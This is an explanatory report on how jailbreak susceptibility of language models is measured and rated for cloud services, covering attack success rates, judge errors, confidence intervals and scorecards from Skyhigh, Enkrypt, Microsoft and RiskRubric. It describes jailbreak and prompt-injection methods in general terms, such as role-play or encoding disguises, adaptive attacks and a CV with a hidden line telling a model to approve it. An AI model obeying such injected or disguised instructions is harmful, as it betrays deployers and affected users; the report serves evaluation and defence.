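# Jailbreak susceptibility as a risk rating for language models in cloud services

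## What a jailbreak is and how success is counted

A jailbreak is user input that gets an AI language model to produce something its developer or deployer meant it to withhold. Companies that buy cloud services running on such models now see ratings of how easily this happens, which is usually called jailbreak susceptibility. Some ratings are just "high", "medium" or "low". Most start with a tester sending a system a batch of attacks and a person or program deciding how many worked. The meaning of that count depends on how the tester defined a jailbreak and on who or what judged the attacks.

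### The model and the service around it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next token and adding it to the text so far. A draft amendment to the joint vocabulary of two international standards bodies defines tokens as units of content that a model treats as meaningful (ISO/IEC, 2025). In practice, a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers train the model on a very large amount of text, from which it picks up the patterns of language and a good deal of knowledge.

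Most companies that offer an AI feature don't train the model behind it. They use a hosted model, which they reach through a provider's service. If a bank uses a hosted model for a chatbot on its website, the bank is the deployer and the company that trained the model is the developer. When a customer types a question, the bank's software combines the bank's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), perhaps some documents from the bank's files, and the customer's message into one long text. The model continues that text, and the continuation becomes the reply.

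Several safeguards can stand between the question and the reply:

- Input filters check the request and block it if it looks dangerous.
- Refusal training, which the developer does before release, makes the model itself decline certain requests.
- Output filters check the reply before the customer sees it.
- Monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations, often after the fact.

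The deployer controls some of these. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a design for services that run on small language models, checks inputs, sorts requests by intent, retrieves documents, and checks outputs. The rules for all four steps are in the deployer's configuration, not the model, so the deployer can tighten them without retraining anything, or replace the model and keep the rules.

The question of how easily a model can be jailbroken is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the system, since the answer for the bare model may differ a lot from the answer for the bank's chatbot. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test from an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) expect systems with added guardrails to resist jailbreaks better than bare models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts,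 recommends layering safeguards but notes that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The reason is that a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The model receives the bank's rules, the fetched documents and the customer's message all as tokens. Developers can train it to give some of that text priority over the rest, but training only makes the model more likely to do so and doesn't guarantee it.

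Prompt injection is the general name for attacks that exploit this. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the MLCommons test, takes its definition from a forthcoming update to the standard ISO/IEC 22989. Under that definition, a prompt injection attack relies on the contents of an input instruction to produce unintended outputs, "circumventing limitations, constraints, or filters" imposed by the system's design. When the instruction comes from a user, the attack is usually called jailbreaking, and the system ends up doing "something that its developers did not intend for it to do".

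A jailbreak differs from an indirect prompt injection in who writes the offending text and what the text is for. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter, who is the user, has done nothing wrong; the candidate put the attack in the CV. This is indirect prompt injection, and it need not involve any forbidden content. A jailbreak comes from the user, who wants something the safeguards are meant to stop. Goel and colleagues treat jailbreaking as the kind of prompt injection that aims to get around a safety policy.

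The software developer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a note on a report by the US standards agency NIST, calls it a mistake to classify jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. His objection has some merit, because David C describes prompt injection as a flaw in applications that join their own instructions to untrusted content, and a person can jailbreak a model with no application around it. The ISO/IEC wording isn't settled either. The European catalogue entry for *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) lists the amendment as unpublished, with a publication date in March 2027. For reading a rating, the classification matters less than the scope, because a reader can learn little from a jailbreak score about how the same service handles a document containing malicious instructions.

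### Two meanings of "intended purpose"

Definitions of jailbreaking lean on what somebody intended, and for a cloud service there are at least two somebodies.

The model's developer has a safety policy that rules out help with things such as weapons and child abuse material for every user and product. Academic definitions of a jailbreak usually refer to this policy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, defines a jailbreak as a procedure that aims to make a safety-trained model violate its safety policies.

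The deployer has a narrower aim. The bank wants a chatbot that answers questions about accounts and cards. If a customer talks it into writing a poem about the sea, it has strayed from that purpose without breaking any safety policy. Explaining how to make a nerve agent would do both. The definition in Skyhigh Security's *LLM Risk Attributes for Skyhigh Cloud Registry*, content "misaligned with its intended purpose", can mean a departure from either the bank's purpose or the safety policy.

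In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether models keep to the job a deployer gives them. They used system prompts to turn each model into 21 single-purpose assistants, such as a bank helper, and asked harmless exam questions unrelated to the assistant's job. They also asked versions that another model had rewritten to look relevant. Llama-3.3 (70B), an open model, refused 70% of the plain off-topic questions but only 4% of the disguised ones. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95% of both. The figures have aged, but the spread shows how much the choice of model can matter even when no dangerous content is involved.

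The deployer's set-up mattered about as much. When Lei and colleagues added a reminder of the system prompt after each user message, Llama's refusal rate on disguised questions rose from 4% to 85%. But with the same reminder, another open model, Gemma-3 (27B), accepted only 37% of legitimate questions, down from 74%.

An outside tester who sends harmful requests to a bare model can measure its compliance with the developer's policy but not with the bank's purpose, because the model hasn't been given the bank's instructions.

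### Susceptibility, severity and risk

Susceptibility is how easily a system can be jailbroken, under a stated set of attacks and a stated test of success. Severity is how much harm a particular jailbreak technique makes possible. A highly susceptible system may allow only minor harm, as with a chatbot that anyone can coax into swearing. Another chatbot might resist nearly every attack but give detailed help with a biological weapon in response to one obscure technique. A success rate would rank the first chatbot as worse, even though the second chatbot's jailbreak is more severe.

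Maple and colleagues define risk as the likelihood of a hazardous outcome combined with the severity of its consequences. The likelihood depends on the model's susceptibility, but also on how many people try to jailbreak it and what they want. The consequences depend partly on what the service can do. If a model can call other software, David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. A chatbot that can move money between accounts is therefore riskier than one that only answers questions about opening hours, even if both run on the same model and get the same jailbreak score.

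### The attack success rate

The most common measure of susceptibility is the attack success rate (ASR). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks "judged successful in eliciting undesirable behaviors". The measure has three components.

The harmful requests are plain statements of what the attacker wants. They should be ones the system would normally refuse, because if it answers them without a jailbreak, a "successful" attack hasn't overcome a refusal.

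An attack is a way of transforming a request, for instance by wrapping it in a role-play or encoding it. Attacks can be static, meaning fixed in advance, or adaptive, meaning revised based on the target's responses. Many attacks can be applied to the same request.

The **judge** is the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a successful jailbreak. In *SoK*, the judge is a function that takes the response and the original request and returns true or false. It doesn't take the disguised version of the request, because the disguise may hide what the attacker wanted.

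The measured success rate depends on the judge's standard. A model can avoid refusing a harmful request and still give a useless answer, such as a vague paragraph. A judge that checks only for refusals will count that answer as a breach, while one that checks whether it fulfils the request will not.

Suppose a tester applies ten attacks to each of ten harmful requests and sends the resulting 100 prompts to a system. If the judge marks 18 of the responses as breaches, the attack success rate (ASR) is 18%.

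There are two ways to count success here. If the 18 breaches are spread over nine of the ten requests, then 18% of the attacks worked, but an attacker who tried all ten attacks on each request would get what they wanted for 90% of the requests. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how often a single try works and the second how often repeated tries do. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies differ over which one they report, and often don't make it clear.

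### When the judge is wrong

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless response that the judge counts as a breach, and a false negative is a real breach that the judge misses. To find them, somebody needs a better source of truth, usually people who read the responses carefully against a written standard. Suppose such readers go through all 100 responses in the example and find this:

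| | Real breach | Not a breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says breach | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Judge says no breach | 4 | 78 | 82 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the judge's flags that were correct, here 12 out of 18, or 67%. Recall is the share of real breaches that the judge flagged, here 12 out of 16, or 75%. The measured success rate of 18% is close to the true rate of 16% only because the six false positives and four false negatives nearly cancelled out, and there is no reason to expect that in general.

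Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless responses, then on average

$$\text{ASR} = \text{recall} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

In the example, FPR is 6 out of 84, about 7%, and the formula gives back 18%. If $\alpha$ is zero, only the second term, the judge's false alarms, remains, so a system that resists every attack would still score an ASR of 7% with this judge. Error rates on that scale are realistic. MLCommons reported a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7% for the judge in its 2025 draft benchmark.

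### How precise the percentage is

Even with a perfect judge, 100 tests are only a sample, and another batch of similar prompts might have produced 14 breaches, or 23. Testers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. If they repeated the whole exercise many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

The textbook method adds and subtracts a margin from the measured rate, which gives 10.5% to 25.5% here. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this method is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%. Jailbreak tests often have both. With no breaches in 100 tests, the textbook interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the system can't be breached.

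The Wilson interval avoids this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which compared methods on small AI evaluations, recommends it for yes-or-no data. With $n$ tests, a measured rate $\hat{p}$, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives it as

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{\frac{z}{2n}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \sqrt{4n\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + z^2}$$

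For 18 breaches in 100 tests, the centre is 19.2% and the margin is 7.5 points, so the interval runs from about 12% to 27%. For no breaches in 100 tests, it runs from 0% to 3.7%, a much more sensible conclusion. More tests narrow the interval. For example, 180 breaches in 1,000 tests would give roughly 16% to 21%.

Recall and precision also need intervals, which tend to be wider because they are calculated from fewer cases. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* gives the example of a recall of 88% measured on 30 positive cases, where the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 96%.

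The interval accounts only for sampling variation, not for the judge's mistakes. If only 6 of the 18 flagged responses had been real breaches, and the judge had missed none, the true success rate in that batch would have been 6%, half the bottom of the interval. Running ten times as many tests with the same judge would have produced a narrower interval around the wrong number. Maple and colleagues withheld detailed results for individual systems partly because any margin of error they could have reported would have reflected only sampling variation.

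The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, but 100 prompts made from ten requests are not. If the system is weak on one request, several of the ten attacks on it may succeed together. The sample is then equivalent to a smaller independent one, so the correct interval is wider than 12% to 27%, possibly much wider.

The result also depends on which requests and attacks the tester chose. The confidence interval describes how the system would do against more prompts of the same sort. It doesn't cover requests from a domain the tester left out, or an attacker who reads each refusal and adjusts the next attempt.

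## Skyhigh's high, medium and low ratings for cloud services

Employees often sign up for cloud services without asking the IT department, which security teams call shadow IT. Companies can manage this with a cloud access security broker (CASB), a product that sits between employees and cloud services. It uses network traffic to identify who is using which service, and it enforces the company's rules, for instance by blocking a file-sharing site or stopping anyone from uploading customer records to it. The security team needs information about each service before writing these rules, so the broker comes with a registry of cloud services that includes descriptions and risk scores.

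Skyhigh Security sells one of these brokers. According to its *Saved View to Identify AI Services with High-Risk LLM Attributes*, the company's registry lists over 550 AI services, along with ordinary services that have an AI feature. Each service that uses a large language model gets eight extra ratings of high, medium or low, including one for jailbreak. The others cover toxicity, bias, malware, harmful content, chemical and biological threats, and how the model measures up against two published frameworks, one from NIST and one from the security non-profit OWASP.

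In the Skyhigh blog post *LLM Attributes Every CISO Should Track Today*, Warudkar (2026) points out that an app can pass every conventional security check while its underlying model still leaks data or writes unsafe code. Warudkar recommends scoring each model on measures that include jailbreak resistance, and using the scores to limit what sensitive departments may use.

### From a test of the model to a rating of the service

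Skyhigh doesn't test the models itself. The rater is Enkrypt AI, a Boston start-up that VentureBeat profiled when it launched a public leaderboard of model safety in May 2024. Enkrypt works by red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, as Skyhigh Security's *LLM Risk Attributes for AI Category Services* explains. The jailbreak rating then reaches the customer in three steps:

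1. Enkrypt attacks a model and records the percentage of attacks that worked.
2. Skyhigh takes Enkrypt's score and sorts it into a risk band: high, medium or low.
3. Every service in the registry that uses that model displays the model's band.

Each band also has a number, which Skyhigh uses when it combines ratings. The numbers below come from Skyhigh Security's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

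| Rating shown | Value | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | Enkrypt has tested the model |
| Medium | 40 | Enkrypt has tested the model |
| Low | 10 | Enkrypt has tested the model |
| Not publicly known | 50 | The service uses a language model that Enkrypt has no result for |
| Not applicable | 0 | The service has no language model |

These are points on Skyhigh's own scale. A value of 80 doesn't mean that 80% of the attacks worked.

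Neither Skyhigh's nor Enkrypt AI's public documentation gives the percentage at which a model is rated high risk. Enkrypt AI's *LLM Safety Leaderboard API Documentation* describes scores, ranks and percentiles that other companies can download, but no high, medium or low bands, so Skyhigh seems to sort the models into bands itself. It might use fixed percentages, or it might go by rank and rate, say, the worst third of models high. If it goes by rank, a model could move from medium to high just because other models improved, without anyone testing it again.

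A customer also can't tell how close a model is to the boundary between two ratings. If one model scores just below the boundary between low and medium and another just above it, the registry gives the first a 10 and the second a 40, even though the difference in their test results could easily be sampling noise. In the earlier example, 18 breaches in 100 tests had an interval of about 12% to 27%. If a cut-off fell inside that range, the model's rating would depend partly on chance.

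### The rating has no default effect on the overall score

The registry gives every service an overall risk score, but the jailbreak rating doesn't affect it by default because Skyhigh Security gives all eight language-model attributes a weight of zero. The chart on the service's Artificial Intelligence tab stays blank for the same reason. A customer who wants the attributes to count has to change their weights in the risk settings.

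Administrators can already filter the registry by jailbreak rating, and the reports they download include it. A ready-made view shows which services with a high rating their employees use, and Skyhigh Security suggests blocking specific services as one possible response. A company could therefore block a service because of its jailbreak rating, even though that rating does not affect the service's official risk score.

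### What Enkrypt's scores measure

The jailbreak score on Enkrypt AI's *LLM Safety Leaderboard* is an attack success rate, so a score of 18% means that 18% of the jailbreak tests breached the model.

When Enkrypt AI (2024) launched the leaderboard, a model's overall risk score was the simple average of its scores for jailbreak, bias, malware and toxicity. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo ranked safest of 36 models. MediaPost's *No, You're Not Hallucinating, But Now There's A Leaderboard For That* lists the model's scores as 0% for jailbreak, 38.27% for bias, 21.78% for malware and 0.86% for toxicity, which average 15.23%. The 0% jailbreak score means only that none of Enkrypt's own jailbreak tests succeeded.

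Enkrypt has since changed the scheme. The leaderboard now leads with a rating from 5 (safe) to 0 (risky), which Enkrypt AI calculates from what it calls the NIST risk score. Despite the name, this is Enkrypt's own number, organised around risks that NIST has described. It is the average success rate across five tests: bias, harmful content, toxicity, insecure code, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. A risk score of 0 gives a rating of 5, a score of 25 gives 3, and a score of 62.5 gives 0. Those three points lie on a straight line:

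$$\text{rating} = 5 - \frac{\text{NIST risk score}}{12.5}$$

Every 12.5 percentage points of risk thus cost a model one point of rating.

Jailbreak is no longer one of the components. The sample data for OpenAI's GPT-4o in Enkrypt AI's *v2 Scores list* show how far apart the two numbers can be:

| Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Bias | 82.17% |
| Harmful content | 42.22% |
| Insecure code | 31.11% |
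| Toxicity | 8.64% |
| CBRN | 5.67% |
| **Average (NIST risk score)** | **34%** |
| Jailbreak, listed separately | 8.53% |

A risk score of 34 gives a rating of about 2.3 out of 5. Nearly half of the score comes from the bias test. Tripling the jailbreak score wouldn't change the rating unless the same weakness also showed up in the other five tests. It might well show up there, since Enkrypt uses jailbreak techniques in those tests too, but a reader can't work out either the jailbreak score or the rating from the other. Somebody who wants to know about jailbreaks has to use the separate jailbreak score instead of the rating.

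Enkrypt also publishes an OWASP score, which averages the same five tests with different weights. Bias has a weight of 17, insecure code 18, and the other three tests 10 each. GPT-4o scores 39 instead of 34 only because of this weighting.

A change of scheme can matter much more than that. In Enkrypt AI's *v1 Scores list*, which documents the four-category version, the sample entry for GPT-4o has a jailbreak score of 25%, about three times the 8.53% in the newer sample. Both are documentation examples, and some detailed figures in the older one are obviously placeholders, because every heading has the same 215 failures in 225 tests. But the category scores average exactly to the risk score shown, so they may be real. If they are, either the model behind the name changed or the test did. Any cut-off between 8.53% and 25% would put the two results in different bands. Skyhigh doesn't specify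 which version of the jailbreak score it uses.

Even the phrase "risk score" has had more than one meaning. Enkrypt AI's *v2 Model Summary* gives Llama-2-13b, an older open model from Meta, a risk score of 20.1%, which is the share of all 3,817 tests that the model failed. But 2,200 of those were toxicity tests, of which it failed only 0.45%, while it failed 89% of the bias tests and 77% of the insecure code tests. The leaderboard's own definition requires each of the five categories to count equally, which would make the score 37.2%. On the 5-to-0 scale, the model would get 3.4 by the first method and 2.0 by the second.

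### Which attacks, which judge, and how often

Enkrypt AI's *Run Leaderboard*, a page of developer documentation, calls the recipe for leaderboard tests "frozen", meaning that nobody who submits a model can change the prompts, attack methods or judge. This is a sensible way to make scores comparable, since differences in scores could otherwise come from differences in the attacks. But on that page Enkrypt doesn't publish the prompts, identify the judge or give the judge's error rates. Without the error rates, an outsider can't correct a score for false alarms and missed breaches. Only staff of Enkrypt and of Anaconda, a software company, can start a leaderboard run. Anaconda bought Enkrypt in August and said that existing products would continue unchanged (Anaconda, 2026).

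The Llama-2 sample does give some idea of the mix. Enkrypt AI's *Attack Methods Reference* sorts the techniques on its testing platform into three classes. Baseline tests put the harmful request to the model directly, with no disguise. Evasion attacks change the form of the request, for example by translating it. In adaptive attacks, a second model does the revising. The sample result uses older labels for roughly the same progression:

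| Method | Tests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (the plain request) | 2,072 | 25.34% |
| Single shot (one prepared attack) | 1,685 | 13.95% |
| Iterative (revised after each reply) | 60 | 15% |

More than half of these tests contain no jailbreak technique. Plain requests worked more often than attacks, but the three groups may not contain the same requests, so this doesn't show that disguising a request makes a model safer.

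The 60 iterative tests most closely resemble what a determined attacker would do, but they make up only 1.6% of the total, so their results have almost no influence on the overall score. Nine of them succeeded, a rate of 15%, with a wide Wilson interval of about 8% to 26% because there were so few tests. Enkrypt AI itself describes a common pattern in which a model refuses every direct request but complies when the attacker adapts, and a score dominated by direct requests would make such a model look good. The sample is from January 2025, and Enkrypt may have changed the proportions since.

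The sample does include the number of tests, so a reader can calculate a confidence interval. Enkrypt AI doesn't publish any intervals itself, although its *Why LLM Safety Leaderboards Matter* (2025) criticizes a competing leaderboard from Microsoft for omitting them.

Enkrypt's retesting schedule is also unclear. In 2024 its co-founder told VentureBeat that the company would test most new models on the day of release and update the leaderboard weekly when models changed. The current documentation describes the leaderboard only as "regularly updated". Neither statement specifies when Enkrypt retests a model that hasn't changed. Such a model becomes easier to jailbreak as people discover new techniques, and its score won't reflect this until Enkrypt tests it again. Enkrypt's data include the date of each test, but Skyhigh's description of the registry doesn't mention a test date next to the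 band, so a customer may not know how old a rating is.

Enkrypt has also rebuilt its testing platform. Enkrypt AI's *What's New* lists attack techniques that the company added in the rebuild and a few that it dropped. If the leaderboard's testing method changed at the same time, scores from before and after aren't comparable unless Enkrypt retested the older models, and it hasn't announced whether it did.

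Customers can do some testing themselves with Enkrypt AI's "fixed jailbreak benchmark", for which they supply only the system to attack. This would be a useful check on the registry if the same test produced the leaderboard's jailbreak score, but Enkrypt doesn't state that it does.

Enkrypt has a commercial interest in the results because it sells guardrails against the risks it rates. The registry page links to Enkrypt next to the scores, and Enkrypt AI's *Get a GenAI Risk Assessment* is a sales form that opens with the question "From Skyhigh Security?". This is a reason to want outsiders to be able to reproduce the scores, though it doesn't show that the scores are wrong. Outsiders can't reproduce them because the recipe is unpublished.

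### Unknown models

Skyhigh labels a service "Not publicly known" whenever the service uses a language model for which Enkrypt has no result. A vendor that openly uses a model Enkrypt hasn't tested gets this label, even though the wording suggests secrecy. A vendor that keeps its model secret would presumably get it too.

Suppose one note-taking app runs on a model with a medium jailbreak rating and has a value of 40, while another runs on a new model that Enkrypt hasn't tested yet and has a value of 50. The second app looks riskier only because its model is untested, though that model may be much more resistant to jailbreaks. If the first vendor upgraded to the new model, its app's value would immediately rise from 40 to 50.

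There is a reasonable argument for this, because a cautious buyer should treat missing information as a bad sign, and a penalty encourages vendors to disclose their models. Still, 50 is a bit harsher than a lack of information justifies: if high, medium and low were equally likely, the expected value would be about 43. The incentive also reverses for vendors using models with a high risk rating, the ones that matter most. Their services have a value of 80, which they could lower to 50 by no longer disclosing which model they use.

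### What averaging does to a high rating

The registry also gives each service a combined AI risk score of 3 (low), 6 (medium) or 9 (high). Skyhigh Security's *Filtering AI Services by Risk Type* explains that this score depends on the average of the jailbreak, toxicity, bias and malware attributes. The other four attributes, including CBRN threats, don't affect it. A service with an unknown model gets a 6, and one without a language model gets "NA".

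Consider a service with a high rating for jailbreak and low ratings for toxicity, bias and malware. Using the published values, its average is

$$\frac{80 + 10 + 10 + 10}{4} = 27.5$$

which is well below the 40 of a service with medium ratings throughout. Skyhigh doesn't publish the cut-offs for the average either, so 27.5 could come out as a 3 or a 6. It can't sensibly come out as a 9.

The published rules do narrow things down a little. Four unknown attributes average 50, and Skyhigh counts that as medium. If it arrives at this by the same averaging, and if a higher average never produces a lower score, then everything from 40 to 50 must be a 6:

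| Jailbreak | Toxicity | Bias | Malware | Average | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Low | 10 | 3 |
| High | Low | Low | Low | 27.5 | 3 or 6 |
| Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | 32.5 | 3 or 6 |
| Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | 40 | 6 |
| High | Low | Low | High | 45 | 6 |
| High | Medium | Medium | Medium | 50 | 6 |
| High | High | High | Low | 62.5 | 6 or 9 |
| High | High | High | High | 80 | 9 |

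On this reading, a high jailbreak rating cannot make a service high-risk if all its other ratings are medium or lower. An administrator could find such a service by filtering the registry on the jailbreak attribute, but not by filtering for high-risk AI services.

An average doesn't suit these risks well, because a low risk in one area usually can't make up for a high risk in another. If someone can talk a banking assistant into skipping a verification step, the assistant's politeness doesn't reduce the harm to the bank. Taking the worst of the four ratings would avoid this problem, but it would mark many more services as high-risk, perhaps so many that the filter would stop being useful.

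Enkrypt's own averages have the same weakness in the other direction, because one bad category can dominate the total. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku had a risk score of 34.83 in the 2024 ranking. VentureBeat reported that it did decently on everything except bias, where it gave unfair answers over 90% of the time. Because the score averages four categories, bias alone accounts for more than 22 of those points. A buyer worried only about jailbreaks would have learned very little from the total.

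### A test result or a detected incident?

Skyhigh Security describes the jailbreak rating in two inconsistent ways. Its list of use cases says it calculates the score when it "detects that a model within an AI service has been manipulated". Its example is a financial chatbot manipulated into revealing internal security procedures or getting around transaction limits. This suggests that Skyhigh calculates the score after an incident. But a note further down the same page attributes the score to Enkrypt, which tests models by attacking them.

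The score almost certainly comes from testing the model. If it came from watching real conversations, Skyhigh could score any service its customers used, whether or not Enkrypt had tested the model, and the label "not publicly known" wouldn't depend on Enkrypt's list. The financial example doesn't fit a test of a bare model, though, because a bare model has no internal procedures to reveal or transactions to approve.

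Someone who takes the incident account literally could mistake a high rating for evidence that an attacker had already broken into the service, and a low one for evidence that nobody had. Skyhigh Security's view of high-risk jailbreak services also has a version that lists users, described as people who "have attempted jailbreak prompts" or have links to jailbreak activity. If the view selects services by their rating, as its definition suggests, an employee could be listed for translating an email with an app rated high-risk. A security team would need to see the prompts before accusing anyone.

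### A model's rating on a service's page

Because the band comes from the model, any two services on the same model have the same band for this attribute in the registry. One might be a bank's assistant with strict instructions and filters on input and output, while the other passes every message straight to the model.

Enkrypt AI's platform lets a user declare the target as a bare model (the default), a chatbot with a defined purpose, or an agent that can use tools, and it changes both the prompts and the judge to match. Skyhigh's definition of a jailbreak refers to an intended purpose, so it would require the chatbot setting. But testing hundreds of services one at a time would cost far more than testing each model once, and it would need access that vendors may not want to give.

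Many services also let the user choose between several models, or send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a better one. Skyhigh doesn't explain which model's band such a service displays. Other services modify a model. According to Enkrypt research that MediaPost reported, a model can become significantly less resistant to jailbreaks when it is fine-tuned (trained further on a company's own examples) or compressed to make it cheaper to run. A vendor that did either would still be using a model with a familiar name, so the registry might well show the original's band. Warudkar advises buyers to find out exactly which model a service uses, how often it changes, and whether the vendor fine-tunes it on customer data.

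## Other scorecards for choosing a model, and whether they agree

A buyer who has found out which model a service uses can look it up on other scorecards. Microsoft ranks models by safety in the catalogue where its Azure cloud customers choose them. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security guidance for cloud users, gives models letter grades through RiskRubric.ai. F5, which sells security products, publishes an index called CASI. Like Enkrypt's scores, all three started out as ratings of the bare model, so they should rank models in roughly the same order.

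### Microsoft's safety leaderboard

Liu announced the ranking as a preview in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (June 2025). Microsoft's *Model benchmarks* still calls it a preview and advises against relying on preview features in production. The score is an attack success rate on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests from 2024, and a lower score is better.

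Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* contains 400 harmful requests. The original evaluation applied 16 attack methods to them and judged the replies with a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) built on the open model Llama-2-13B. Microsoft uses the same judging method but sends the requests without the attacks and with its own filters switched off. Its "attack success rate" is therefore the share of undisguised harmful requests that the model complies with. A model could refuse all 400 and still comply when a request is framed as role-play.

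The requests cover seven topics in three groups, and one group is copyright violations. Microsoft combines the groups into one score, so reproducing a copyrighted text can count against a model in the same way as helping with a chemical weapon. Customers can also see a separate ranking for each group.

Microsoft runs the leaderboard's tests itself and earns money when customers use the models. It gives priority to models it sells directly when choosing which to include. Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* says the company hasn't evaluated the other models in its catalogue, including Anthropic's, against its responsible-AI standards. Microsoft adds models and test sets to the leaderboard as they become available, with no fixed schedule.

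### What happens to an old public test set

Anyone can download HarmBench, so a developer can train a model to refuse its 400 requests. This can also happen by accident if the requests end up in the model's training data. The success rate then falls, but a tester can't tell from the score alone whether the model has become better at refusing harmful requests in general or has only learned to recognise these 400. To find out, the tester would have to write new requests of the same kind and compare the results.

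Liu concedes that most safety benchmarks are also saturated, meaning the best models all score close to perfect. If one model complies with 8 of the 400 requests and another with 4, the difference could easily be chance, even though the first rate is twice the second. The 95% Wilson intervals for the two rates overlap, at 1.0% to 3.9% and 0.4% to 2.5%.

Stanford AIMS lists HarmBench as saturated, though this seems true only of the leading models. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), a collection of safety tests, includes HarmBench "to measure the efficacy of jailbreaking techniques", but its leaderboard sends the plain requests too and uses a different judge. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reproduces the results as of November 2025, on a scale where 1 is safest. GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92, while Llama 4 Maverick scored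 0.66, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.65, DeepSeek's R1 0.47 and Grok 4 0.40. The test could still identify models that were bad at refusing plain requests.

Published attacks seem to lose effectiveness in a similar way. CalypsoAI (2025), the start-up that created CASI, reported that a well-known conversational attack from early 2024 was working less and less often, while two attacks it had developed still worked well. It suspected developers of "teaching to the test". CalypsoAI's attacks may have been stronger, but that wouldn't explain why the published one became less effective.

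### Enkrypt's objections, applied to Enkrypt

Enkrypt AI published a critique of Microsoft's leaderboard less than a month after the launch. Enkrypt is a competitor, and its article recommends Enkrypt's own leaderboard. Most of the objections are fair, but several also apply to Enkrypt.

An unweighted success rate treats a mild lapse and a dangerous set of instructions as equally bad. Enkrypt's main risk score has this flaw because it is a plain average of success percentages. Its OWASP score is weighted, but by how many types of vulnerability each test relates to rather than how much harm a failure could do, so insecure code counts for more than help with chemical or nuclear weapons.

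Enkrypt also objects that static public data inflate scores over time. Its own prompts aren't public, so developers can't train on them directly. But its scores can still inflate, because it uses a fixed set of attacks, which gets easier to resist as developers fix known weaknesses. Keeping the prompts secret also means that customers have to take their quality on trust, whereas anyone can read HarmBench's requests and judge them.

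Enkrypt's own scores also lack the confidence intervals that it criticises Microsoft for omitting. Its criticism that Microsoft tests only direct requests is stronger, since Enkrypt's tests also include disguised and adaptive attacks. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) similarly argues that HarmBench, which tests single messages by design, understates the risk from attackers who keep trying.

Its weakest objection is that Microsoft turns its filters off for HarmBench but leaves them on for WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge. Microsoft explains that those filters don't target the subjects in WMDP, so they probably make little difference. WMDP also has its own leaderboard and doesn't affect the main safety ranking.

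### RiskRubric's letter grades

RiskRubric.ai opened to the public in September 2025. Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric.ai Now Generally Available as the First-Ever AI Model Risk Leaderboard* (2025) names Noma Security, Haize Labs and Harmonic Security as partners. The ratings are free to read, and Noma's software automates the tests.

RiskRubric tests each model with more than 1,000 prompts to check its consistency and more than 200 adversarial prompts (Sima, 2025, *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*). Its closest equivalent to a jailbreak rating is an indicator called "direct prompt injection susceptibility" (Reavis, 2025, *RiskRubric*). The tester logs transcripts that show where the model ignored its restrictions, so a security team can examine the actual failures. That is more useful than a percentage, but 200 prompts is a small sample. If 20 of 200 succeeded, the 95% confidence interval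 for the success rate would run from about 7% to 15%.

The jailbreak results count toward one of six "pillars", each scored from 0 to 100. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) gives the original weights: 25% for security, 20% each for reliability and privacy, 15% each for transparency and safety, and 5% for reputation. The combined score determines a grade from A to F. In *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (Hugging Face, 2025), the scores ranged from 47 to 94 with a median of 81, and 54% of models got an A or a B.

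Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, suggests that companies set a minimum score for buying or deploying a model, and gives 75 as an example. Consider a model that scores 40 for security, 60 for safety and 95 for everything else. If the total is a weighted average, it comes to

$$0.25 \times 40 + 0.15 \times 60 + 0.60 \times 95 = 76$$

and the model passes despite its poor security score. A company worried about jailbreaks should set a minimum for the security pillar instead, which it can do because RiskRubric publishes the pillar scores.

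In June 2026 the Alliance announced a second version, planned for launch in the third quarter. Besides models, it covers AI agents and the servers that give models access to tools. A new pillar, "excessive agency", replaces reputation, and the weight of security falls to 20%. The model in the example would now get 78 if it scored 95 in the new pillar. Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) bases scores on impact and likelihood as well as attack success rates, which should partly fix the problem of equal weights.

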